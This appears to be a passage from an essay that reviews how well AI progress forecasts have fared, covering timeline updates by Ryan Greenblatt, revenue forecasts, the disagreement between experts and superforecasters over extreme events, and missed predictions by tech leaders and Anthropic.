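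Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts have missed in both directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he moved them later because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had thought quite plausible. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he moved them earlier because time horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than the roughly four times he had expected.

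A simple correction, such as adding a fixed amount to every forecast, would therefore have improved the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts but made those in *AI 2027* worse. Counting the misses also overstates the evidence, because a single burst of progress, such as the one in late 2025 and early 2026, can make dozens of forecasts too low at once. A slow year would likewise make dozens too high.

Forecasts of economic effects show no such pattern. The survey's median for AI companies' revenue was about half the true figure. Part of the error came from an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. But even tripling the correct baseline of $6.4 billion, at the high end of the growth forecasters assumed, gives only $19 billion. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI fell short of its own revenue target. Forecasters also expected public concern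 about AI to rise much more than it did.

Revenue measures what customers pay for AI rather than how much work it does for them, so higher revenue than expected is only indirect evidence of larger effects on the economy. In METR's pilot study, the experts gave a median chance of more than 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that AI progress had tripled in speed. Benchmark results can show who was right about capabilities, but they won't settle the disagreement about these events alone.

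Sceptics have been right to doubt several prominent predictions about AI progress. In 2025 Elon Musk said that chatbots would become smarter than people that year, OpenAI's Sam Altman expected fully autonomous AI to join the workforce, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code by the end of the year. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) points out that none of this had happened by January 2026. Amodei's prediction, which was about all code, came closer to being true of Anthropic's own.

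Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes this prediction specific enough to prove wrong and argues that it is unlikely to come true. The essay gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but calls for intermediate predictions so that people could check whether the forecast is on track before the deadline.
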